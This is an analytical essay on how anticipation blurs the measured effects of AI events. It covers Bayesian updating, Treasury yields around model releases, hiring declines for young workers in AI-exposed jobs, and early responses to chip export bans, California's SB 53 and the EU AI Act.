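If a result E was certain in advance, so that P(E) = 1, then P(E | H) is also 1 for any hypothesis H with nonzero prior probability, and so P(H | E) = P(H). Since P(E | H) can never exceed 1, a result can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1/P(E). For a result that people thought 90% likely, the limit is 1.11. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, so the limit for that result is about 14. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

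An unsurprising result can still count against a hypothesis that predicted something else. GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, which was close to the ordinary trend and so made a much faster one less likely. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* called the result strong evidence against the steepest curve in the AI 2027 scenario, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. According to Todd, models did not reach three hours until April 2026.

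The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayes' rule gives the wrong answer about some famous evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists regard this as some of the best early evidence for the theory. But the observation was already well known, so its probability was about 1, and by Bayes' rule it could not have raised anyone's confidence in general relativity. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

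One counterfactual reply, which Colin Howson defended, is to ask how probable the result would have been for someone who knew everything except the result. Suppose a new training method has a 50% chance of working, and a 10-point gain has a probability of 80% if it works and 20% if it doesn't, or 50% overall. Learning of the gain raises the probability that the method works to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 80%. If a reliable leak reveals the gain a month early, that increase happens on the day of the leak, and nothing changes on release day. The counterfactual calculation still counts the gain as raising the probability from 50% to 80%.

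It is hard to decide what else the person would have known. Someone who didn't know how well reasoning models did in 2024 would probably also have had different views about investment, chips and later models, and we can't determine exactly which ones. Dated forecasts help, because a probability written down before the leak doesn't need to be reconstructed. They can't help with a hypothesis that nobody had thought of at the time, such as general relativity in 1859.

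### How much of an event a price change captures

Prices also respond only to the part of an event that investors did not expect. Suppose an asset is worth v without some event and v + V with it, and investors give the event a probability of p. Leaving out interest and risk aversion, the price beforehand is

(1 − p) × v + p × (v + V) = v + pV

If the event happens, the price rises to v + V, a change of (1 − p)V. If it doesn't, the price falls to v, a change of −pV. With p = 0.9 and V = 10, the price rises by 1 if the event happens and falls by 9 if it does not. The average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, as it must be if the investors' probabilities are right.

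In the earlier identity, φ, the part already in the baseline, is pV. Dividing the measured change by 1 − p gives the full value, as Fenaroli divided by 1 − k to allow for early reactions to school funding. The correction is very sensitive to p when the event was likely. A rise of 1 implies a full value of 5 if p was 0.8, 10 if it was 0.9 and 20 if it was 0.95. If p was 1, the price doesn't change, whatever the full value is.

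### Bond yields around thirty releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for such reactions in US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds because the payments are fixed, so a change in price mostly reflects how investors value money at a future date. A share price also depends on expected profits.

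A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys the bond now and holds it until it is repaid, and the yield falls when the bond's price rises. On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Many of the releases came close together, and 16 of the 30 dates were in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression in which each day's change in yield can reflect several releases at once. They added up the daily effects over windows of 15 or 30 trading days on either side of a release.

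Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, including when the first general AI system will appear. They labelled 17 releases "faster" because the median forecast for that date moved earlier around the time of the release, and the other 13 "slower" because it moved later.

Two tests check whether the falls in yields could be due to chance. The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in each calendar year as the real set, and counts how often they give a result at least as extreme as the real one. It assumes that labs' release dates are effectively random within a year. The time-shift test keeps the real dates and shifts the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It allows for labs reacting to each other's releases, but assumes that daily yield changes behave the same way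 throughout the period. It also leaves out releases after July 7, 2025, which makes it weaker. The p-values below are corrected for the number of bond series tested.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

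Uncorrected results for single maturities look stronger. For ten-year Treasury bonds and all 30 releases, the permutation test gives a p-value below 0.01 with the shorter window and 0.04 with the longer one. The time-shift test gives 0.04 and 0.19. Doubling the smaller of each test's two p-values gives one corrected figure per test. For all 30 releases, these figures are 0.078 and 0.16, so the pooled evidence is only suggestive. For the "faster" releases, they are 0.014 and 0.06.

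A significant fall in one group and no significant fall in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A more direct check is whether yields fell further when the forecast date moved closer. With the 15-day window, they did. The rank correlation for ten-year bonds was 0.50, or 0.61 for inflation-protected ones, and the corrected p-value across all maturities was 0.003. With the 30-day window, the corrected p-value was 0.441.

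No single release produces the pattern, although leaving out some combinations of two or three dates makes the "faster" result insignificant. For longer maturities, that result remained significant when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic news and market volatility, and when they drew the random dates only from central bank meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases or Treasury auctions. Evidence from 30 dates in about three years is still thin, and the longer window weakens it in every test of the "faster" group.

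### Leaks and slow forecasts

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some people had access early. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

If investors learned something from such access before the window opened, the baseline already includes that part of their reaction, so Andrews and Farboodi expect such leaks to make their estimates too small. Opening the window earlier captures more of the reaction to a leak but also more unrelated news, as with a larger k.

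The early fall is a pre-trend, though, and leaks are only one possible explanation. Seven days of access for a few testers doesn't obviously account for two or three weeks of falling yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) mentions a prediction market on the week of GPT-5's release that began to move on August 3, four days before the model came out. Word of a model's abilities could spread earlier than word of its release date, but other economic news could also have lowered yields in the weeks before some releases.

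The Metaculus forecasts are an imperfect measure of surprise too. Nobody trades on them, so Andrews and Farboodi expect them to move more slowly than prices. If forecasters take three weeks to digest a model, their revision may come around the time of the next release. In February 2025, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the 17th, 24th and 27th, so all three were classified using nearly the same movement in the forecast. Random classification errors would make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference would be larger than the measured one. But the errors may not be random if forecasters and investors were both reacting to other news.

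The forecast question is also narrow, since it requires a single system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. Investors may care about other abilities, which could explain why yields didn't rise around "slower" releases. On a different Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around "faster" releases and 0.5 around "slower" ones. By that measure, even the "slower" releases were mildly good news. But this forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so nearly all of the movement comes from the earliest releases.

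### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning the developer keeps their weights (the numbers learned in training) private. Björkegren, working from an earlier version of their study, added models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. His sample has 23 open and 24 closed releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release, over a window of 15 trading days on either side. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

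A researcher with only the pooled figure would report that AI releases don't affect bond yields. As with the business owners in Kenya, opposite responses can cancel out in the average. Björkegren's firmest results are the fall around closed releases and the gap between the two kinds. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases is hard to tell from the general trend in yields.

If you divide a sample in enough ways, one division will produce opposite results by chance. Björkegren also compared releases by performance, by distance from the best model of the time and by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, and found no meaningful differences. The lack of a difference by forecast movement conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The samples differ, since half of Björkegren's releases are open and his data end earlier. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases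 from Meta and DeepSeek, which publish their weights, yields still fell around releases in the "faster" group, but with less statistical significance.

The opposite responses also make it harder to interpret yields as investors' judgment of AI capability, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may instead be responding to who will profit from the technology or how quickly it will spread. The release dates could also coincide with other market movements, though those movements would have to run in opposite directions for the two kinds of model.

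### What the fall in yields could mean

In standard theory, news of faster AI progress should raise yields, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or fear that they won't be alive. Yields fell instead. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as a catastrophe or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these would add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

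Under other theories, lower yields are compatible with faster growth. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less. Wealthy people also save more of what they gain, and their savings push up bond prices. Or faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation. The S&P 500 and chipmaker Nvidia's share price mostly moved no differently than they did around random dates. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

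The direction of the average is puzzling because, if investors' expectations were right, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel over many releases. Björkegren notes that a consistent fall would make sense if AI kept surprising investors in the same direction, and Todd's record of forecasts makes that plausible. The direction may also partly reflect a sample that contains only models that came out. In the earlier example, a study of events that happened would find a rise of 1 every time and would miss the falls of 9.

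### Designs built on surprise

A better study would ask forecasters for a range of likely scores on named tests shortly before outsiders first get access to each release. The surprise is the difference between the actual score and the median forecast, and the researchers would compare its size with the change in prices over a short window.

Suppose the old model scored 60, the median forecast for the new model was 70, and it scores 74. Yields then fall by 2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or 0.5 for each of the 4 unexpected points. If investors respond equally to expected and unexpected progress, the full 14-point rise lowered yields by 7 basis points, 5 of them earlier, as expectations formed. A single release could never establish this, because other news moves yields every day. Over many releases, larger surprises should go with larger changes in yields, and models that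 score below the forecast should raise yields.

The forecasters' expectations would have to roughly match investors' expectations, or the measured surprise will differ from the surprise to investors. A prediction market on the scores would help, since its prices would move when results leaked and so would date the leaks. Researchers should also include postponed and cancelled releases. When investors think a release is 90% likely, a cancellation should move asset prices nine times as far as the release would, so even a few cancellations could be informative.

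## Whether employers acted before AI could do the work

Since late 2022, employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen well behind their employment in other jobs. But demand for workers in the exposed jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The early weakness may have had nothing to do with AI, or employers may have cut back in anticipation of it. The early and later declines may also be one continuous decline with a single cause.

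### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using existing ratings of how susceptible each task is to automation by language models.

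Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of AI displacing workers across the economy.

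The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. Departures can't explain it, because the rate at which young people left their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed work as elsewhere.

Two checks make the gap smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a shortfall of 18 percentage points when they compare only the most and least exposed groups, but this halves to 9 when they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation. They note that this control may remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches. The second check uses a national household survey, in which the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and changes to the survey's population weights may explain some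 of the difference elsewhere. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

### A decline that began in early 2022

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the early fall in hiring was mostly not caused by employers anticipating AI. In their data on 238 million American job postings, vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. About 38% of workers in the most exposed group are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed group, and the two economists consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.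 Both work at Google, which sells AI, so they have an interest in the answer, but other researchers have found the same timing.

A general hiring slowdown could also look like a problem specific to young workers. If employers in an occupation stop hiring for a year but lay nobody off, workers who turn 26 leave the 22–25 age band and nobody replaces them. The band shrinks by a quarter, while older bands stay level because younger colleagues age into them.

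A single cut in hiring can look like a growing one in employment data. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 25, all of whom joined at 22, and employers permanently reduce the yearly intake to 80. As the larger cohorts age out of the band, employment falls from 400 to 380 after a year, then to 360, 340 and finally 320. A single cut in 2022 could therefore produce a gap that widens until 2026. Ageing probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where people in exposed and unexposed occupations start work at more similar ages. They also find that the gap in young people's hiring rates opened after 2022.

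*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, uses a different measure of exposure. Postings for exposed jobs began to fall behind before 2022. There was no clear further break after ChatGPT, and the gap stabilised after 2023. Junior and senior postings within exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel, as Iscenko and Curto Millet also found. The gap may not have stabilised everywhere, since the Dallas Fed reports that existing Texas firms with more exposure had cut postings by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026.

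Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, estimated the risk of claiming unemployment benefits in 22 broad occupational groups. The risk is normally lower in AI-exposed occupations, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022. In the most exposed occupations, the risk rose before ChatGPT's release and then stabilised.

These records miss many new graduates, who often can't claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a poor job market for graduates in general.

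### Interest rates and the unfinished slide

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen responded to the interest-rate explanation in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Using published estimates of how sensitive each occupation's employment is to interest rates, they found that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. The most exposed jobs did worse than average among both high- and low-sensitivity occupations. However, the sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and don't distinguish young workers from older ones, so they may not capture what happened to trainee programmers in 2022.

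Frank and colleagues use data on unemployment claims and reach the opposite conclusion. When they treat ChatGPT's release as the turning point and leave out interest rates, they find a large effect of AI exposure after the release. That effect almost disappears when they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate. This result is less decisive than it seems, because rates rose steeply at nearly the same time as the other possible causes occurred. Frank and colleagues mention the end of a pandemic hiring boom and a tax change that made software development more expensive, and an interest-rate term could pick up the effect of either.

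In their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accepted that the relative decline for young exposed workers before 2024 was at least partly due to other factors. When they controlled for each firm's overall changes in employment, the decline became significant only in 2024. By August they had improved their data, and the estimates with firm controls had become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

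The pandemic complicates the choice of baseline. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. It was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and fell the remaining 17 points afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction of the pandemic boom should have stopped there.

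That argument is reasonable, but the slide had already lasted 29 months when ChatGPT appeared, averaging about 0.45 points a month (13 points in total). At that pace, the next 43 months would have added about 19 points to the fall, slightly more than the actual 17. So the payroll data are consistent with an AI effect only if the earlier slide would have slowed or stopped by itself. Interest rates later stabilised and then fell, so they are less likely to have kept the slide going, but worse schooling during the pandemic or the spread of remote work could have had a longer effect.

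### What employers could have known

Anticipation is a poor explanation for the decline in spring 2022, because hardly any employers could have foreseen ChatGPT. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, became publicly available only in June 2022. Frank and colleagues note that Copilot was also unlikely to have affected office administrators, architects and lawyers, whose occupational groups showed a similar early rise in unemployment risk. φ in the earlier identity was therefore close to zero that spring, and the decline belongs in δ, the gap in underlying trends.

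Frank and colleagues add that if employers had been anticipating AI, unemployment risk should have kept rising as the tools spread. This is weaker evidence against anticipation than the dates are, because employers who had already made all the cuts they wanted would have had no reason to make more. The risk could therefore have levelled off even if they had been anticipating AI.

Employers had ChatGPT to react to after November 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet object that almost half of the decline among young software developers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with security guarantees for companies, came out only that August, and they find it implausible that firms had reorganised their work so quickly. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI was already doing the work, but a weaker one to anticipation, because a manager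 who expects AI to do a job soon can leave a vacancy unfilled without installing anything.

Employers also have the most reason to wait when hiring trainees. A new graduate costs money to train and repays it over several years, so an employer who thinks the work will disappear has a reason to stop hiring graduates now. But few firms seem to have expected this at first. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. Anticipation could have contributed to the decline in early 2023, but it probably explains little of it, especially since some of the fall in employment was a delayed result of hiring cuts made before ChatGPT.

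From 2024 onwards, employers could have been responding either to AI tools they were using or to tools they expected. The pattern across jobs can't show which. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment fell most in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and not in those where they use it to assist with them. This is evidence that AI played a role, but employers acting on expectations would presumably have cut the same jobs.

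### Cuts made for AI's promise

Executives have since reported that they did act early. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, describe a survey of 1,006 executives from December 2025. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, quotes the main figures:

| What the organisation had done | Share of executives |
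|---|---|
| Made low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Made large staff cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |

Taken literally, large cuts in anticipation of AI were about ten times as common as large cuts due to AI in use.

There are good reasons not to take the answers literally. Work Forward points out that blaming AI makes a company look efficient to investors and can frighten the remaining staff into using the tools. It also sounds better than admitting to weak profits. Frank and colleagues call this "AI washing". Executives have less to gain from telling this story in a survey than in a press release, but they may repeat it anyway or have come to believe it. The survey's sponsor also has an interest. According to HRTech Cube's *Study*, the survey came from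 the Return on AI Institute, a partner of the training company Scaled Agile, and the institute's report concluded that organisations that train their leaders and teams do better with AI.

The percentages also count organisations, not jobs, and an organisation reporting a "low to moderate" cut could have lost only a few jobs. At about the same time, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 748 financial executives how AI was affecting their own firms. Weighted to represent the American economy, their answers implied that AI would reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies expected to cut jobs, and small ones expected to add a few. Many large employers could therefore be making small cuts in anticipation of AI with little effect on total employment.

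The same executives reported bigger productivity gains than their firms' revenue and employment figures implied. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives see are more a wish than a fact. Employers thus seem to believe in larger gains than the measured results show, as an anticipation effect would require.

Employers can expect AI to replace workers without yet acting on that expectation. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to bring at least some job cuts within two years. But nearly two-thirds of the firms in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over a similar period. Those that expected a change tended to foresee less entry-level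 hiring. Neither result shows whether any employer had already cut back.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), the only experiment on this point, gave a random group of German tax advisers information about how much of their work could be automated. They raised their estimates of that share and expected higher revenue and profits, but did not change their plans to hire or dismiss staff. This is better evidence about cause and effect than executives' explanations of their own decisions, but it covers one profession and measures plans instead of actual hiring. Employers may also respond less to information from a researcher than to seeing competitors cut staff.

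### How early cuts could hide a later effect

If some employers reduced their workforce early, a study that begins when they install the tools will measure from the reduced level. The table gives an invented example with four firms that would each hire 100 juniors a year without AI.

| Firm | Hired in 2022 | Hired in 2024, before the tool | Hired in 2026, with the tool | Change from 2024 | Total effect in 2026 |
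|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected AI, and the tool replaces juniors | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 | −20 |
| Expected AI, but the tool disappoints | 100 | 80 | 100 | +20 | 0 |
| Expected nothing, but the tool replaces juniors | 100 | 100 | 80 | −20 | −20 |
| Expected nothing, and the tool does nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A study with 2024 as its baseline finds no change at the first and last firms, although AI reduced hiring at the first by 20 people a year. At the second firm, AI appears to create jobs. A 2022 baseline corrects both errors in this example, but real hiring in 2022 was falling for other reasons, so a study with the earlier baseline would attribute some of that fall to AI.

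The choice between measuring hiring and measuring headcount also matters. The first firm's headcount would keep shrinking for a few years after it cut hiring. Researchers measuring headcount might then find a decline after the tool arrived and attribute it to the tool, while researchers measuring hiring found no decline.

### Matching adoption dates with hiring

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) comes closest to providing the necessary evidence. It links hiring at 5,414 large firms to the date each firm bought Copilot's business version. In simple comparisons around the purchase date, technical hiring was 5.1% lower but technical headcount was 1.8% higher. These results conflict because the firms that bought Copilot had recruited heavily in 2021.

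Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates of routine contract reviews with GitHub, scheduled before Copilot's business version went on sale in January 2023. A review made it easier to buy Copilot but had no other obvious connection with hiring. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. This implies that Copilot reduced quarterly technical hiring by about 29% at firms that bought it because of the review, though the 95% interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. Hiring of accountants did not fall, which is evidence against a general hiring freeze at the time of the review.

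About 4% of firms without Copilot bought it in each month before their review. That share did not rise as the review approached, but it jumped sharply when the review came. Hiring showed no significant pre-trend either. So there is little sign that firms acted early because their own review was near.

The comparison would miss any caution about AI that firms with early and late reviews shared. Between January 2022 and December 2024, the monthly hiring rate at firms that never bought Copilot dropped from 2.7% to 1.8%. Raymond and Dillon attribute much of the decline in technical hiring to wider economic conditions. That is probably right for 2022, but their comparison can't rule out that shared anticipation of AI contributed to the decline after that. They also say they can't separate the effect of gains firms had already made with Copilot from the effect of what managers believed it would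 do. The fall in hiring began about five months after the review, which is consistent with either explanation.

Researchers still need a record of expectations from the same firms. They would ask managers every few months, starting before the firms bought any AI tools, to forecast how many juniors they would hire with and without better AI. They would then link the forecasts to purchase dates, actual use of the tools, and monthly postings, hires and departures by age and role. Researchers can't currently do this with the payroll data because ADP removes the firms' identities, so they can't add adoption dates.

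In such records, anticipation would appear as an early fall in junior hiring that was larger at firms that expected the most from AI than at similar firms that expected little. If hiring fell equally whatever managers expected, interest rates or another common cause would be more likely. A fall that began only once staff were using the tools would suggest that the tools caused it. Firms whose tools disappointed would be especially informative, since those that had held back only because of AI should start hiring juniors again. Researchers could study the effect of expectations that every firm shares by repeating the German experiment with a larger and more varied group of employers and following their actual hiring for several years.

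## Whether AI rules take effect before their start date

Companies often learn of an AI rule a year or more before it applies. They can use that time to comply early, stock up on whatever the rule will restrict, or move the activity to where the rule won't apply. If their conduct doesn't change on the start date, the rule may have had no effect, or most of its effect may have come earlier. The rule may also have required only what companies were already doing.

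### Tax changes with and without notice

Tax laws are a useful precedent because their dates are exact. In *Empirical Evidence on the Aggregate Effects of Anticipated and Unanticipated US Tax Policy Shocks*, Mertens and Ravn (2012) classed an American tax change as anticipated if more than 90 days passed between the president's signature and the day the change took effect, and as a surprise otherwise. They estimated how the economy moved after each kind of change took effect and, for anticipated changes, between signing and taking effect.

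Both surprise and anticipated tax cuts raised output, consumption, investment, hours worked and real wages once they were in force. But an anticipated cut lowered output, investment and hours before it took effect, while real wages rose and consumption did not change significantly. The declines probably happened because businesses and workers put off investment and work until they could keep more of the return.

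As with Medicare Part D, the early reaction lowers the baseline, so a study that starts from the last quarter of the wait would overstate the effect of the cut. Someone who looked only at consumption would miss the early reaction.

The 90-day rule is a rough measure of surprise, because Congress can debate a bill for months before the president signs it, but it separates sudden AI rules from expected ones fairly well. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). That left little time for anyone to prepare, whereas companies had two years' notice of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems.

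### Chips ordered before a ban

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. On April 15, 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the H20 too. The company expected a charge of $5.5 billion, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

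Chinese companies had rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 chips before the restriction. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion of them to China in 2024, about $3 billion a quarter (Fortune, 2025). In the first quarter of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion worth, according to a report in The Information summarised in MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025). The three named companies wanted about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May, according to KrASIA. Only several billion dollars' worth arrived before the restriction. Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion on H20 chips it could no longer deliver, Fortune reported in June.

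This chronology gives no estimate of the restriction's effect. The figures mix orders with deliveries and come partly from anonymous sources. Demand for AI was growing quickly, and nobody knows how many chips the companies would have ordered without the threat of a ban. The orders also came before the official announcement, so moving the reference period back to the announcement date would leave the stockpiling in the baseline.

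Stockpiling can make a rule's effect look too large in data on chip purchases and absent in data on computing power. Suppose Chinese companies normally buy $3 billion of chips a quarter and install them at once. Fearing a ban, they buy $7 billion worth in the last quarter before it and nothing afterwards. Purchases fall by $7 billion, although without the ban they would have been only $3 billion. The companies still have $4 billion of chips in reserve, enough to keep installing them at the usual rate for four months, so a study of computing power in that period would find no effect.

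Companies can also keep computing by evading the rule. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes Chinese companies stockpiling chips whenever they expect new restrictions, but also smuggling chips and renting access to them. It cites a Financial Times report that two companies under American sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, used Nvidia's A100 chips through a cloud provider. Renting may sustain computing for longer than a stockpile, which runs out or becomes outdated.

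Counts of Chinese supercomputers don't show whether US export controls took effect before their start date. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the number of Chinese systems added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022, mostly before the first controls, and rose again in 2024, after the US had tightened them. Chinese owners may have published less to avoid American scrutiny, so the counts may reflect changes in disclosure as well as in what companies built. The paper describes the effect of reduced disclosure on its coverage as limited.

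### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Steptoe, the law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law sets no standards for the framework's content (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but companies must follow what they publish. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

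| Period | Developers' published practice |
|---|---|
| Before the bill's final form (September 2023 to March 2025) | The first company publishes a framework in September 2023, sixteen promise to do so in May 2024, and twelve have done so by March 2025 |
| While the legislature considered it (April to September 2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issue new versions |
| Between signature and start (October to December 2025) | The count is still twelve; Anthropic publishes a separate compliance plan on December 19 |
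| After the start (evidence to June 2026) | The same five companies have fuller frameworks, but four of them have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development |

The counts come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and its December update, and the version dates come from the Future of Life Institute (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major developer to detail its plan for complying with the California law. The last row comes from the *AI Safety Index*.

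The number of companies with a framework did not change between March and December 2025, so there is no sign that passing the law prompted more companies to adopt one. Early compliance poorly explains the existing frameworks, since the first appeared two years before Newsom signed the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law while stricter ones failed, so legislators seem to have followed the companies. But some companies may have published frameworks to prevent a stricter law, like the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

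SB 53 may still matter if it stops companies from dropping their frameworks later. A before-and-after study would miss this effect because it wouldn't show a decline that the law prevented.

The frameworks' quality had far more room to change. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria shortly before the law took effect. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The Future of Life Institute later found that five companies had fuller frameworks, which suggests some improvement, but it used a different grading method. European deadlines fell in the same period, so the updates can't be credited to California alone.

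In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used the same method to study framework revisions before and after SB 53's start date, January 1, 2026. The law requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu compared successive versions and calculated the share of material changes that a reader could not fully identify from the company's account. This share was 60% before the start date (92 of 153 changes) and 67% after it (160 of 239). Zhu makes no causal claim, because there were only three revisions before that date and five after it.

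The two groups also contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and their combined share rose only slightly, from 61% to 63%. Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. xAI isn't in these figures because Zhu found no account of any of its revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. Zhu relied heavily on language models to code the changes, and no second person coded them independently.

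Early compliance can't easily explain this null result either, since 60% left plenty of room to improve. A simpler explanation is that the law requires a justification, not a list of changes. A company can explain why it revised its framework without identifying each commitment it changed.

The law could even encourage companies to promise less, because breaking their own framework can cost them up to $1 million per violation. The weaker pause pledges fit this explanation, but some of the companies cite competition instead. In Zhu's data, 78% of the changes to existing commitments before the law took effect weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72% afterwards. Some companies only relocated commitments, as when Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments to its compliance document, so someone who read only the main framework would count them as removed.

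### Europe's staggered dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2, 2025. The EU's AI Office could enforce this only from August 2, 2026, a gap that *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes as a year's leeway. A study that assumes the effect began in August 2025 would therefore date it too late for developers who prepared in advance and too early for those who waited until they could be fined.

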